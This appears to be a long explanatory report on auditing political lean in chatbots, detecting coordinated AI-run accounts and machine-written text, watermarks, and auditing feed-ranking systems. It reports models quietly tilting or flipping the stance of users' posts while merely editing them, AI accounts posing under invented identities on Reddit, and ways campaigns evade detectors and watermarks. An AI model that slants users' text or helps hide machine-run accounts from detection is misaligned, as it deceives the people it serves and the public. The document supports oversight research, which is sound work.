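For six topics, the researchers drew up to 200 Twitter posts on each side. They gave each model three differently worded requests, such as to polish the post or make it more engaging, and collected five rewrites for each. Five automatic classifiers scored each text by comparing it with typical human posts for and against the topic. Together, the classifiers correctly classified 82% of human posts about feminism and 92% of those about climate change.

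With up to 400 posts and 15 rewrites of each, a model could produce 6,000 values of *β* on one topic. Tsirtsis and colleagues analysed them with a mixed-effects model, which separates the average lean from other sources of variation:

*β* = *α* + *γs* + *u* + *v* + *ε*

Here *α* is the average lean, *s* is the side the original post took, and *γ* is how much that side affects the lean. *u* and *v* account for differences between posts and between wordings of the request, and *ε* is the remaining variation.

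The term for a post's original side separates a lean from added emphasis. An editor that makes every post more forceful might move supporters' posts from 0.70 to 0.80 and opponents' posts from 0.30 to 0.20. The average change is zero, so there is no lean. If the same posts instead moved to 0.85 and 0.35, the average change would be +0.10, a lean toward the supporters' side.

The term *u* is needed because 15 rewrites of one post are not 15 independent pieces of evidence. If half of the variation in *β* lies between posts, 6,000 rewrites carry as much information as 6,000 ÷ (1 + 14 × 0.5) = 750 independent ones. Ignoring this would make the reported margin of error almost three times too narrow.

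Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google, edited posts in favour of feminism, abortion, acknowledging climate change, Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump, and against atheism. For some other models, the lean on a few topics was too small to distinguish from zero. Left-wing bias alone cannot explain the pattern, since the edits favoured both Clinton and Trump. Part of the reason may be that polishing a post makes it more positive about whoever it mentions.

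These estimates leave out rewrites that changed sides. Such rewrites were common on some topics, as the table shows for Gemma and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. The table's last two rows come from a related task in which the models turned a one-sentence argument into a post.

| Topic | Gemma: for → against | Gemma: against → for | GPT: for → against | GPT: against → for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feminism | 0.4% | 60.8% | 0.9% | 18.8% |
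| Acknowledging climate change | 6.4% | 56.7% | 0.6% | 14.9% |
| Abortion | 1.7% | 16.6% | 0.9% | 5.6% |
| Hillary Clinton | 0.7% | 11.7% | 0.5% | 2.3% |
| Donald Trump | 7.9% | 7.7% | 2.7% | 3.6% |
| Atheism | 19.3% | 1.3% | 1.5% | 3.6% |
| Gun control | 0.2% | 31.6% | 0.6% | 20.8% |
| Death penalty | 21.8% | 0.3% | 11.2% | 1.6% |

Some rewrites clearly switch a post's side. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, rewrote a post that called abortion murder and gave it a pro-choice hashtag. Most of these switches go in the direction of the lean, so leaving them out probably makes the main estimates too small. Tsirtsis and colleagues found, however, that including them did not change the overall conclusions.

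The researchers also checked whether their scores changed with political content. When they instructed Gemma to support conservative views, its lean in favour of abortion weakened, and with stronger instructions it reversed. This is good evidence that the scores track opinion, but tone could still cause a constant error. The classifiers learned to recognise each side from human posts. If opponents of feminism tend to write more rudely than supporters, a polite rewrite of an opponent's post could score as more feminist than it is.

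Asking the models for their opinions would have been a poor substitute for the editing experiment. Their direct statements correlated with their editing at 0.41, which accounts for only about a sixth of the variation in how they edit (0.41² ≈ 0.17). On atheism, the models' statements were favourable but their edits were not.

### Personal leans that cancel out

Tests run from a new account will miss any lean that depends on who is asking. The Center for Information Technology Policy designed its memory audit to catch such leans. The 160 participants installed a browser extension that sent questions through their own ChatGPT accounts. The questions covered subjects such as the Senate candidates' positions, the effects of tariffs and how to vote.

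The extension submitted each question four times, twice with memory on and twice with it off. Two AI judges, one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, then rated every answer from −3 (favouring the Democratic side) to +3 (favouring the Republican side), without being told which setting had produced it.

Asking the same question twice with memory off shows how much the answers vary by chance. A memory-on answer differed from a memory-off answer by 0.12 SD more than two memory-off answers differed from each other. That increase is about 0.1 points on the seven-point scale. For example, if two memory-off answers typically differed by 0.50 SD, a memory-on answer and a memory-off answer would typically differ by 0.62 SD. In a separate calculation of direction, the shift was 0.10 SD towards the user's own party.

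Only 2 of the 576 answers about how to vote contained an explicit endorsement, so an audit that counted only those would have found almost nothing.

These figures may understate the effect of personalisation, because chatbots can often see a user's name and approximate location even with memory off. The results are also preliminary. An early summary of the audit, which the journalism site Nieman Lab quoted on 10 November, described significant differences in structure between the two kinds of answer, including in their citation of government websites. But the Center for Information Technology Policy, in its own account of 18 November, reported no substantial differences in sources or tone.

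An average over all users can completely hide a lean that depends on the user's party. Let *p* be −1 for a Democrat and +1 for a Republican, and write the lean of an answer as *a* + *bp*, where *a* is the lean everyone receives and *b* sets how much the lean depends on party. If *a* is 0 and *b* is 0.10 SD, an audit with equal numbers from each party will find an average lean of zero, even though the two groups receive answers 0.20 SD apart.

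If such answers persuade people, they can widen disagreement without changing the national average. Suppose 60% of Democrats and 32% of Republicans support road pricing, and the groups are the same size, so overall support is 46%. If each group moves two points further in its own direction, to 62% and 30%, overall support stays at 46%, but the gap between the parties grows from 28 points to 32. An audit therefore has to estimate *b* as well as *a*.

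An easier way to look for leans that depend on the user is to add a phrase such as "I am a Democrat" to the question. Cen and colleagues tried this and found that every model changed its answers to some extent, with Google's Gemini models the most sensitive and OpenAI's the least. They measured how much the answers changed but not which party the answers favoured. Few users state their party this way, so the method is also weak evidence of what a chatbot infers from months of ordinary conversation.

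### Detecting a change over time

An investigator does not need to define a neutral answer to check whether an assistant became more favourable to road pricing after an update. *Don't Change My View* (Kröger and Barkett, 2025) adapts a permutation test for this purpose. The test checks whether two batches of answers differ by more than random variation would explain.

1. Write a few open questions on the topic and collect several answers to each. These form the first batch.
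2. Later, put the same questions to the system the same number of times to form a second batch.
3. Convert every answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and average the embeddings in each batch.
4. Calculate how similar the two averages are.
5. For each question, mix the answers from both batches, divide them at random into two new groups, and calculate the similarity again. Repeat this many times.
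6. Count how often the random groups are at least as dissimilar as the real batches. If this happens in fewer than 5% of the shuffles, report a change.

To measure the test's errors, Kröger and Barkett altered the system prompts of several models, leaving some prompts unchanged as controls. They used only five questions for each kind of alteration.

| Alteration to the system prompt | Model | Changes detected | False alarms |
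|---|---|---|---|
| Religious viewpoint | GPT-4o mini | 73 of 77 | 1 of 23 |
| Religious viewpoint | GPT-4o | 73 of 77 | 1 of 23 |
| Religious viewpoint | Claude Sonnet 4 | 76 of 77 | 1 of 23 |
| Unstated sympathy for a conspiracy theory | GPT-4o mini | 62 of 62 | 0 of 38 |
| Unstated sympathy for a conspiracy theory | GPT-4o | 62 of 62 | 1 of 38 |
| Unstated sympathy for a conspiracy theory | Claude Sonnet 4 | 61 of 62 | 1 of 38 |
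| Conservative Christian slant | Grok 4 | 37 of 37 | 0 of 13 |

In total, the test missed 10 of 454 changes and gave 5 false alarms in 196 controls. The conspiracy results are the most impressive because the questions were about general politics and never mentioned the theory. The Grok result is weaker evidence than it looks because all 37 detections were of the same hand-written change. Kröger and Barkett tested only changes to system prompts, so the error rates may not hold for a lean caused by retraining or web search.

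The test cannot detect a lean that was already present when the investigator collected the first batch. If the assistant favoured road pricing then and nothing has changed since, the two batches will match. The test also does not show which way the answers have moved or whether the change involves opinion. Kröger and Barkett note that even spelling mistakes in a system prompt can set it off. A positive result is therefore a reason to have judges score both batches blind.

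Testing many topics also produces false alarms. An investigator who monitors 50 topics at the 5% level should expect 50 × 0.05 = 2.5 false alarms in every round, even if nothing has changed. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one is 92%. A stricter threshold of 0.1% for each topic lowers that chance to about 5%, but makes real changes easier to miss. The investigator can also repeat the test on any topic that raises an alarm. This requires fresh answers from both periods, which can't be collected from an old version after the company withdraws it, so it is wise to collect twice as many answers as necessary at the start and keep half in reserve.

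### What a changing system looks like

An MIT-led study by Cen and colleagues gives an idea of what such monitoring would find. The researchers wrote 573 questions about the 2024 US election, prepared 22 versions of each, and sent them to 12 models almost every day from 23 July to 12 November. They collected more than 16 million responses, according to Kulp (2025), in *MIT researchers studied 16 million election-related AI responses*, and spent about $33,500.

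Some answers shifted abruptly and stayed shifted. One such shift in GPT-4o's answers, on 2 October, coincided with a new version of the model. Another, on 3 September, appeared in several Claude and GPT models at once, and Cen and colleagues could not explain it. Two rival companies are unlikely to have changed their models on the same day, so a change in the researchers' own software may have caused it. The Perplexity model they used also changed around that date, though they do not connect the two events.

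The abrupt changes in the answers were often trivial. Before 3 September, Claude 3.5 Sonnet typically answered one question about vote shares by saying that an accurate prediction was impossible. Afterwards, it apologised and said that it could not predict the result. A permutation test might well detect this difference, but the new wording seems very unlikely to change anyone's vote.

The answers also fluctuated from day to day in models that had no internet access, even with the setting that controls randomness at zero. An investigator who compares one day in July with one day in October could mistake such a fluctuation for a trend. Control questions, whose answers should not depend on the news, can help identify the cause of a shift. Cen and colleagues included questions about mathematics, medicine and the candidates' earlier careers. If the answers to these questions shift too, the cause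 is probably a general update or a fault in the equipment. If only the answers about current events shift, the news is a possible cause, at least for models that can search the web.

How researchers collect answers can create a pattern in them. To save money, the researchers cut answers off after 128 tokens (short pieces of text). Some models with web search used those tokens to restate the question, so their answers looked more alike than the full answers would have.

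MIT researchers have since begun a similar project on how chatbots answer questions about elections. According to Hsu in *Voters Are Asking A.I. About Elections. The Answers Can Vary by User*, they said it was too early for firm conclusions about bias because they were still working out how to analyse the data rigorously.

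## Finding machine-run accounts and machine-written text in public debate

Investigators studying a social network don't know which system, if any, produced each post, as they would when auditing an assistant. If posts in favour of road pricing multiply, some may come from AI agents, some from people who used a model to polish their wording, and some from a campaign that pays people to post. To tell these apart, investigators look for accounts that act together and for text that a model wrote.

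### Linking accounts that act together

Each account in a campaign can pass for an ordinary person, so investigators compare accounts with one another. *Beyond Disinformation* (2026) explains that they assume genuine users behave somewhat differently from one another. Members of covert groups may also avoid following or befriending each other, so *Detecting Coordinated Activities Through Temporal, Multiplex, and Collaborative Analysis* (2025) recommends inferring their ties from behaviour. The usual procedure has five steps.

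1. Collect traces of each account's activity, such as its links, hashtags, reposts, wording and posting times, and any technical infrastructure behind it.
2. Score how similar each pair of accounts is.
3. Estimate how similar the pair would be by chance, and link only the pairs that exceed this.
4. Extract clusters of linked accounts.
5. Look for evidence that one person or organisation controls the cluster.

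Posting times show why the third step matters. If two accounts each post in 200 randomly chosen minutes of a week, which has 10,080 minutes, they should share about 200 × 200 ÷ 10,080 ≈ 4 of them. The probability of sharing 40 is less than 1 in 10²⁵, so chance is not a credible explanation. However, a news event that both accounts followed could credibly explain the overlap. If each account posted in 60 of the 90 minutes of a televised debate on road pricing, the debate alone would produce about 60 × 60 ÷ 90 = 40 matches.

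Less extreme coincidences are bound to occur when there are many accounts. Two accounts that post at this rate have about a 1 in 1,600 chance of sharing at least 12 minutes. But 10,000 such accounts form almost 50 million pairs, and about 31,000 of them would share that many by chance.

Similar content needs the same caution, because busy accounts that share popular items will overlap even without coordination. In *A null model to detect coordinated online behavior*, Silva, Pote and colleagues (2026) estimate how much overlap to expect by chance. They randomly reassign items among accounts while roughly preserving each account's activity and each item's popularity. In hashtag data from a Cuban operation, they found two pairs of accounts with almost the same similarity, about 0.74 out of 1. Chance would produce that score less than 1% of the time for the less active pair, but more than 90%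 of the time for the busier one.

Silva and colleagues tested their method on nine operations that platforms had already identified. On average, their best version ranked an operation's account as more suspicious than an ordinary account about 75% of the time. The figure was close to 100% for a Venezuelan operation but only 34% for an Iranian one, whose accounts looked less suspicious than ordinary ones.

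A cluster of similar accounts is weak evidence of a campaign. *Statistical Detectability of Coordination* (Iannucci, Matakos and Kivelä, 2026) examined data on 26 known operations, split by seven kinds of action, such as using a hashtag or reposting a message. In 51 of the resulting datasets, one version of the paper's theory predicted that the operation would be too faint to detect. A search for tightly linked accounts still found a group more densely linked than chance would predict in 47 of the 51, but the group matched the operation better than a random selection in only 15.

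Some methods always flag some accounts, even if nobody is coordinating. *Israel-Hamas War on X* (2026) describes a search among 49,333 accounts that kept only the top 1 in 100,000 similarity scores. Because a cutoff like this always returns some matches, the researchers had to examine each cluster by hand.

Small campaigns are especially hard to find. Iannucci and colleagues give each pair of accounts a score that averages 0, with a standard deviation of 1, when the accounts act independently. One of their tests can detect a group of *k* accounts among *n* when the group's average score exceeds √*n* ÷ (*k* − 1). Among 10,000 accounts, the average score must exceed 1 for the test to detect a campaign of 101 accounts, and 5 for a campaign of 21. Combining four independent kinds of action would ideally halve these thresholds. The gain was smaller in real operations, partly because different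 members took part in different kinds of action.

Even a real cluster may consist of fans, union members or people copying a trend. *Detecting Coordinated Behaviour on Video-First Platforms* (2025), a study of TikTok, acknowledges that its method probably caught a good deal of similarity that the platform itself encourages. Investigators therefore look for signs of common control, such as shared devices, internet addresses, payment details or website registrations, though outsiders can see few of these.

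### What language models change

A model can easily reword a message for every account. In *TeleTwin*, Antonakaki and Ioannidis (2026) tested how this affects detection by adding invented campaigns to real data from up to 195 Telegram channels covering Middle East conflicts. Each campaign had 5 to 20 fake channels, which mixed the campaign's message with ordinary posts. The scores below give the probability that a detector rates a campaign channel as more suspicious than a real one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

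| What the detector compares | Score against an easy campaign | Score against a harder campaign |
|---|---|---|
| Identical text | 1.00 | 0.36–0.53 when a model rewords each post |
| Posting times | 0.95–0.97 | 0.42–0.54 when posts are spread over six hours |
| Shared links | 1.00 | About 0.5 when posts carry no link |
| Meaning of the posts | 1.00 with four campaign posts a day | 0.87–0.94 with one, vaguer post a day |

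Comparing meaning works much better than the other methods, but less well than the scores in the last row suggest. When campaigns posted once a day, an analyst who checked the ten most suspicious channels would have found at most one campaign channel on average. Catching 80% of the channels in the hardest campaign to detect meant wrongly flagging 17% of the real ones. These false flags affected 30% of channels devoted to alternative geopolitics but 2% of Palestinian and Arab channels, probably because some communities relay the same sources more than others.

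Models also cause the opposite error, making unconnected users look like a campaign. Antonakaki and Ioannidis built a simulated Telegram in which one model wrote for every channel. By the detector's measure, ordinary channels there resembled each other about 40 times as strongly as real ones did. Comparing meaning now scored only about 0.6, and catching 80% of the campaign meant flagging more than half of the uninvolved channels. Real debate is more varied, since most people don't post through the same model. But if 500 drivers who have never been in contact each ask the same assistant to write a post supporting road pricing, a detector may still link them.

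Those 500 posts would probably be similar. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, asked each of 25 models 100 open-ended questions, 50 times each. In 79% of cases, the average similarity between a model's answers to the same question was above 0.8, compared with 0.1 to 0.2 for answers paired at random. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that much of this similarity comes from answering the same question. They found that 20 to 32% of answer pairs that expressed different ideas also exceeded 0.8, and pointed out that Jiang and colleagues had no human answers for comparison. This objection weakens the claim that models have few ideas, but it matters less for detection, because a detector can link similar posts whatever made them similar. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) also cites some evidence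 from creativity tests that people's answers vary more than models' do.

Similar posts don't show that their writers used the same model. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) reports an average distance of 0.10 between two answers from one model, 0.18 between answers from two different models, and 0.90 between answers paired at random.

Coordinated behaviour also doesn't show that a person planned each move. *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents* (2025) describes a simulation in which agents that knew only which others shared their goals coordinated almost as closely as agents that discussed and voted on a strategy, although researchers had given the agents their goals.

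A campaign may also end before anyone looks for it. *LLM Agents Make Collective Belief Dynamics Programmable* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulation with 80 persuading agents placed among 200 simulated people for up to 50 rounds. Removing the agents after round 10 let opinion return almost to where it would have been without them, but removing them after round 30 left about as large a shift as keeping them to the end. LLMs also played the people, so this is weak evidence about how long such shifts last in real people.

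### How well detectors recognise machine-written text

On long English documents, the best detectors now make few mistakes. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) tested the commercial detector Pangram 4.1 and general-purpose models on documents averaging 751 words. Pangram and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon each caught 97% of the entirely AI-written texts. Of 9,687 human texts in English, Pangram wrongly flagged none and Gemini flagged one. One of the researchers works for Pangram, but other tests also found very few false alarms. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) reports that an earlier version, Pangram 4, flagged only 2 of 20,100 web pages from a control period, and *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) found no errors by Pangram or its competitor GPTZero on 200 human and 200 AI texts.

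Detectors can perform much worse on other kinds of text. Pangram 4 caught only 71% of the non-English machine text in the web study. Short posts are even harder to classify, especially if the model that wrote them was fine-tuned, meaning trained further on examples of the style it should imitate. In *When Detection Fails* (2025), Dawkins, Fraser and Kiritchenko gave GPTZero equal numbers of human tweets and tweets by GPT-4o, and it classified 94.5% correctly. After they fine-tuned GPT-4o on 2,000 real tweets, the figure fell to 49.4%, no better than chance. Human readers managed 54%. Fine-tuning each model in the study cost between 3 cents and $26. The study used older models and detectors, and current detectors may do better, but the excellent recent results come from far longer texts. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) shows that detector scores also fell sharply after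 evasion software rewrote the text to seem human.

An investigator who knows a detector's error rates can correct its estimate of how much text is machine-written. If the detector catches a share *s* of machine text and wrongly flags a share *f* of human text, the true share of machine text is (flagged share − *f*) ÷ (*s* − *f*). With *s* at 0.71 and *f* near zero, about 14% of non-English posts are machine-written if the detector flags 10%. The correction fails if the error rates were measured on long articles and the posts are short, or if a campaign has fine-tuned its model.

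Many people write a post themselves and then ask a model to improve it. Desai and colleagues therefore asked models to judge separately who wrote a text's prose and who supplied its ideas. In a sample of 860 documents, Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 94% accuracy on prose and 97% on ideas. Among texts that combined AI prose with a person's ideas, it recognised the AI prose in only 81%, though some of these texts had been edited very lightly. Separating the two helps an investigator distinguish a supporter of road pricing who wanted better grammar from an account whose arguments all came from a model.

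Detectors can sometimes also name the company behind the model. Claude Opus 5.5 named the right company for 98% of texts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models, but no detector exceeded 35% on texts from eight other companies. The detectors usually attributed texts from the Chinese model Kimi K3 to Claude, so an investigator could easily blame the wrong company.

In practice, fact-checkers are rarely certain whether a particular item involved AI. *AI-Generated Disinformation in the UK* (Cunliffe-Jones, O'Leary and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 112 published fact checks of content that might have involved AI, much of it video or audio. Only 33 of the fact checks stated unequivocally that AI was involved.

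### Watermarks

A watermark is a hidden statistical pattern that a developer builds into a model's output. In one well-known design, a secret key selects about half of the possible next words at each step, and the model chooses from that half slightly more often than it otherwise would. Anyone with the key can count the favoured words. If they make up 60% of a 200-word text, the count is 120, which is 2.8 standard deviations above the 100 expected by chance. In a 30-word post, the same 60% is 18 words, only 1.1 standard deviations above the expected 15, which is unconvincing. Pooling 40 such posts from one account raises the excess to 6.9 standard deviations.

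The European Union's AI Act requires companies to make generated text identifiable by machine. According to the law firm Bristows, systems launched from 2 August 2026 had to comply immediately, while older ones had until 2 December. *OpenAI To Watermark ChatGPT Text In The EU, Opens API Opt-In* (Southern, 2026) reports that OpenAI announced in October that it would watermark text from ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex in the EU, and let API customers opt in. OpenAI's tests showed that editing can weaken the mark. OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* describes text watermarking as an early technology with significant limitations, and says researchers will be the first to get access to detection.

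Anthropic is also adding watermarks to Claude's text. *Anthropic Adding Invisible Watermarks to Claude-Generated Text* (Waters, 2026) reports that they may survive copying and some editing. A watermark shows that Claude processed a text but doesn't prove that Claude wrote it, since Claude may only have translated or formatted it. Anthropic has opened watermark detection as a private preview to eligible organisations, including regulators, news media and fact-checkers.

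*What A Claude Watermark Can & Can't Tell You About Authorship* (Southern, 2026) explains that a missing watermark proves little. The text may come from a model that adds no mark, or someone may have edited the mark away. A careful campaign can avoid watermarks by running an open model on its own computers. Watermarks are therefore more likely to reveal an ordinary user who asked ChatGPT to tidy a post than a campaign trying to hide.

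### The Zurich experiment on Reddit

AI accounts can take part in a public debate for months without other participants objecting. Over about four months in late 2024 and early 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich secretly ran AI accounts on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people state an opinion and invite others to argue against it. The accounts posted more than 1,700 comments. Some accounts invented personal histories, including those of a trauma counsellor and of a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. The forum's moderators revealed the experiment in April 2025, after the researchers told them about it.

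In a draft paper, the researchers wrote that users had never raised concerns that AI might have produced the comments. But Reddit's chief legal officer said the company had caught many of the accounts that posted them, presumably with the help of technical records that users could not see.

Methods that compare accounts' messages would have had difficulty detecting the accounts in the experiment, because each comment answered a different person on a different subject and there was no common message to find. The accounts were also not steering opinion in the sense used here, because they argued against whatever view a user had posted. This could change many minds without moving the public in one direction.

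### What AI companies report about campaigns

AI companies can also find campaigns by looking at which customers ask their models for propaganda. In its threat reports, OpenAI has measured the reach of such campaigns with the Breakout Scale, a six-category scale that the investigator Ben Nimmo proposed in 2020.

| Category | How far the campaign has spread |
|---|---|
| 1 | One community on one platform |
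| 2 | Several communities on one platform, or several platforms without spreading beyond the original community |
| 3 | Several communities on several platforms |
| 4 | Coverage in mainstream media |
| 5 | Amplification by celebrities or other prominent people |
| 6 | A policy response or other concrete action, or a call for violence |

In May 2024, OpenAI described five covert operations that had used its models, and rated none of them above Category 2. In April 2025, Anthropic reported a more automated case, in which a commercial operation had used Claude to run more than 100 fake accounts on X and Facebook for clients with different political aims. The operation used the model to write comments and to decide when each account should comment, like or share. The accounts interacted with tens of thousands of real ones, but none of their content went viral.

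These results fit the argument in *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* (2026) that AI makes political content much easier to produce but does not make lasting changes in public opinion much easier to achieve. However, the results are not a representative sample of campaigns, because a company can report only the operations it catches among its own customers and cannot see what people do with open models on their own computers.

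The Breakout Scale also measures how far a message spreads, not whether it persuades anyone. A false story could reach Category 5 because celebrities mocked it. An assistant that slightly favoured road pricing in ten million private conversations would not register on the scale.

### Why finding no campaign does not implicate the model

Platforms and researchers developed these methods to find people who hide behind accounts. Their rules and definitions concern deception about who is speaking, so an investigation succeeds when it identifies the operator. A model can influence opinion without such deception. Its answers to private questions leave no public trace, and the posts it edits for real users come from genuine accounts. In the editing experiment by Tsirtsis and colleagues, models shifted many people's posts in the same direction without any coordinated campaign. Coordination detectors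 would either miss that pattern or wrongly flag the users as part of a campaign.

A search that finds no organised campaign does not prove that the model caused a shift in opinion, because the search may have missed a campaign. Suppose an investigator thinks there is a 50% chance that a quiet campaign is promoting road pricing, and uses a method that would find only 10% of quiet campaigns. If the search finds nothing, the probability of a campaign falls only to 0.45 ÷ (0.45 + 0.50) ≈ 47%. A method that would find 90% of quiet campaigns would lower it to 9%.

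Even if investigators were certain that there was no campaign, other explanations would remain, such as petrol prices or the operator's instructions. If they do find a campaign, the assistant may also have contributed, and evidence about fake accounts cannot show how large its share is.

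## Auditing systems that rank and recommend

An investigator has to look for a ranking system's bias in what it selects, because the system writes nothing itself. Suppose that users of a social network publish 100 posts about road pricing in a day, and half are in favour. If the feed shows a typical user ten of these posts, seven of them in favour, the share in favour is 20 percentage points higher in that user's feed than among all the posts.

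It is harder to tell whether the system caused the tilt. The system learns from what people like, follow and linger over, so this user may get favourable posts because they liked similar ones before. Those likes depended on what the feed had shown them. An auditor can ask a chatbot the same question in a hundred new conversations, but each visit to a feed can change what it shows next.

Researchers use four main designs, which answer different questions.

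| Design | What it can identify | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Scripted test accounts | How the feed responds to behaviour and profile details that the researcher controls | Whether real users see the same things or change their views |
| Feeds donated by users | How what real people see differs from a baseline, such as a chronological feed | Whether the difference changes their views |
| Browser extensions that reorder a real feed | How seeing more or less of some kind of post affects people | Whether the platform's own ranking favours such posts |
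| Experiments run with the platform | How a change to the real ranking affects people | What happens under other versions of the ranking |

### When the script causes the result

If an auditor creates a "supporter" account that likes every post in favour of road pricing and an "opponent" account that only scrolls, comparing their feeds can't show whether the network treats supporters differently. Even if the supporter's feed fills with favourable posts, any account that liked those posts might have received more of them.

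Morosini, Cen and colleagues (2026), in *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*, express the problem in symbols. Let *Y* be the outcome, such as the share of favourable posts, *s* the profile that the platform can see, and *π* the account's behaviour. The auditor has measured

E[*Y* | *s*₁, *π*₁] − E[*Y* | *s*₀, *π*₀],

where E means the average. Profile and behaviour both differ between the two terms, so the result mixes their effects. To isolate the effect of the profile, *π* has to be the same in both.

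Collecting the data can also affect the feed. TikTok videos play automatically when they load, and the platform may count this as interest. *Auditing Algorithmic Personalization in TikTok Comment Sections* (2026) therefore introduces a way to record recommendations without registering a view.

To keep behaviour constant, Morosini and colleagues had GPT-4o run 1,120 accounts on X for 24 days from election day in November 2024. They wrote 14 personas and assigned each to 80 accounts. GPT-4o read each post and decided, from the persona's description, whether to like it, follow its author, read the replies or ignore it. Accounts with the same persona differed only in the age on the profile, the gender suggested by the name or the location suggested by the internet address. Averaged over all personas, these differences had little clear effect. Of 252 comparisons, 26 were statistically significant,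 about twice the 13 expected by chance, and the effects ran in different directions for different personas.

Each account also split its time between X's algorithmic For You feed and its chronological Following feed. Right-leaning posts made up 14.9% of the chronological feed and about 18% of the algorithmic one, a relative increase of 23%. The share of left-leaning posts was 6% lower in the algorithmic feed, a difference within the margin of error.

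These comparisons still depend on how GPT-4o simulates each persona. The algorithmic feed showed left-leaning personas 80% more toxic posts than the chronological feed did, but made no clear difference for right-leaning personas. X may treat the two groups differently, or GPT-4o's left-leaning personas may click on different posts than real left-leaning people do.

Auditors can base test accounts on real users' viewing histories instead of inventing behaviour. In *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues, 2023), four accounts watched the same 60 videos from a real user's history. One account then watched the next 60 videos in that history, while the others followed simple rules, such as always choosing the top recommendation. The researchers did this for 125 users, most of whom watched at least some far-right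 channels. On average, the accounts that followed recommendations watched less partisan material than the real users had, and the gap was widest for users who had watched the most partisan material.

Without the copied history, auditors might have recorded partisan recommendations and blamed YouTube for them. But YouTube was already recommending videos to the real users when they built up that history. The experiment can therefore show that YouTube made their viewing more moderate after the copied history ended, but not how they acquired their tastes.

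### Feeds that users donate

Donated feeds show what a platform gives to real people who have long histories of using it. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) collected two sets of tweets from each of 806 Twitter users in February 2023. One set held the first ten tweets that the algorithm would have shown, and the other held the ten most recent from accounts the person followed. Participants rated the tweets in random order. The tweets the algorithm chose expressed more anger (0.47 SD) and more hostility towards the reader's political opponents (0.24 SD), and they left readers feeling worse about those opponents (0.17 SD). Participants rated each tweet separately, so the ratings are weak evidence of any lasting change.

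For *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) collected a larger sample of posts. In summer 2023, participants used a browser extension to save the first 100 posts in both their chronological and algorithmic feeds on X. Conservative posts made up 14.6% of the chronological feeds and 17.1% of the algorithmic ones. After allowing for differences between users, the researchers put the relative increase at 20%, close to the 23% that Morosini and colleagues later found with scripted accounts. Both studies, whose designs have different weaknesses, found that X's algorithm raised the share of conservative posts.

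Whether the algorithmic feed leaned right depends on the baseline. It leaned right compared with the chronological feed, but left compared with equal space for both sides, since liberal posts made up 33% of it, nearly twice the conservative share.

Donors may also be unusual. Only 784 people, or 13% of those who completed the first survey, ran the extension at that stage, and it worked only in Chrome on a desktop computer.

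### Reordering a real feed

A browser extension can also change what people see, so researchers can run an experiment without the platform's help. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) reports such an experiment with 1,256 X users during the 2024 US election campaign. *Science* published the work in 2025.

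The extension sent each batch of posts to a server, where an LLM checked the political ones for eight features, including partisan animosity and support for political violence. A post with at least four of them counted as hostile. After three days without changes, the extension altered the feeds of randomly chosen participants for a week. In one experiment, with 727 people, it moved hostile posts far down the feed and cut exposure to them by 91%. In the other, with 529, it inserted hostile posts and raised exposure by 23%.

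Participants rated their warmth towards the opposing party from 0 to 100 degrees. Those who saw fewer hostile posts ended 2.11 degrees warmer than their control group (95% confidence interval 0.15 to 4.06), and those who saw more ended 2.48 degrees colder (0.17 to 4.79). Each interval nearly includes zero, but the two results support each other because they went in opposite, predicted directions. Most participants (74%) said the extension had no effect on their experience of X, so they were probably not just giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

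This is good evidence that selection alone can change how people feel about their opponents. It does not show that X's own ranking does so, because the researchers decided which posts to move.

*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tested five alternative rankings on Facebook, Reddit and X at once, following 9,386 people for up to six months around the 2024 election. One ranking favoured posts that showed compassion or reasoning and demoted insults and outrage. Taken together, the five reduced hostility between parties by 0.027 SD, and the gap between people's warmth towards their own party and the other one fell by about 1.5 degrees. Hostility between parties was one of ten outcomes named in advance, and the effect only just met the usual 5% threshold, so it needs repeating.

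Stray and colleagues expect the effect would be larger if a platform adopted such a ranking. Their extension could not work in mobile apps, where most people use social media, and it left the feeds of participants' friends unchanged. It also gave politicians and journalists no reason to post differently.

### The 2020 Facebook and Instagram experiments

Working with a platform removes some of these limits. During the 2020 US election, academics worked with researchers at Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, to alter the feeds of consenting users. They published the first results in 2023.

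Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023), in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, studied 23,377 Facebook users from 24 September to 23 December 2020. For the treated group, Facebook demoted all content from friends, pages and groups that shared the user's politics. Such sources supplied 36.2% of what this group saw, against 53.7% in the control group. None of the eight attitudes measured changed detectably, and the researchers could rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more. Smaller effects remain possible, and the effect that Stray and colleagues reported is less than a quarter of that threshold.

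Under the terms of the project, Meta could not block publication, and the lead academics had the final say over the analysis.

In a companion experiment, reported in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (2023), Andrew Guess and colleagues moved Facebook and Instagram users to a chronological feed. The users spent much less time on the platforms and saw more political and untrustworthy content, though those on Facebook saw less uncivil content. The change had no detectable effect on their polarisation or political attitudes.

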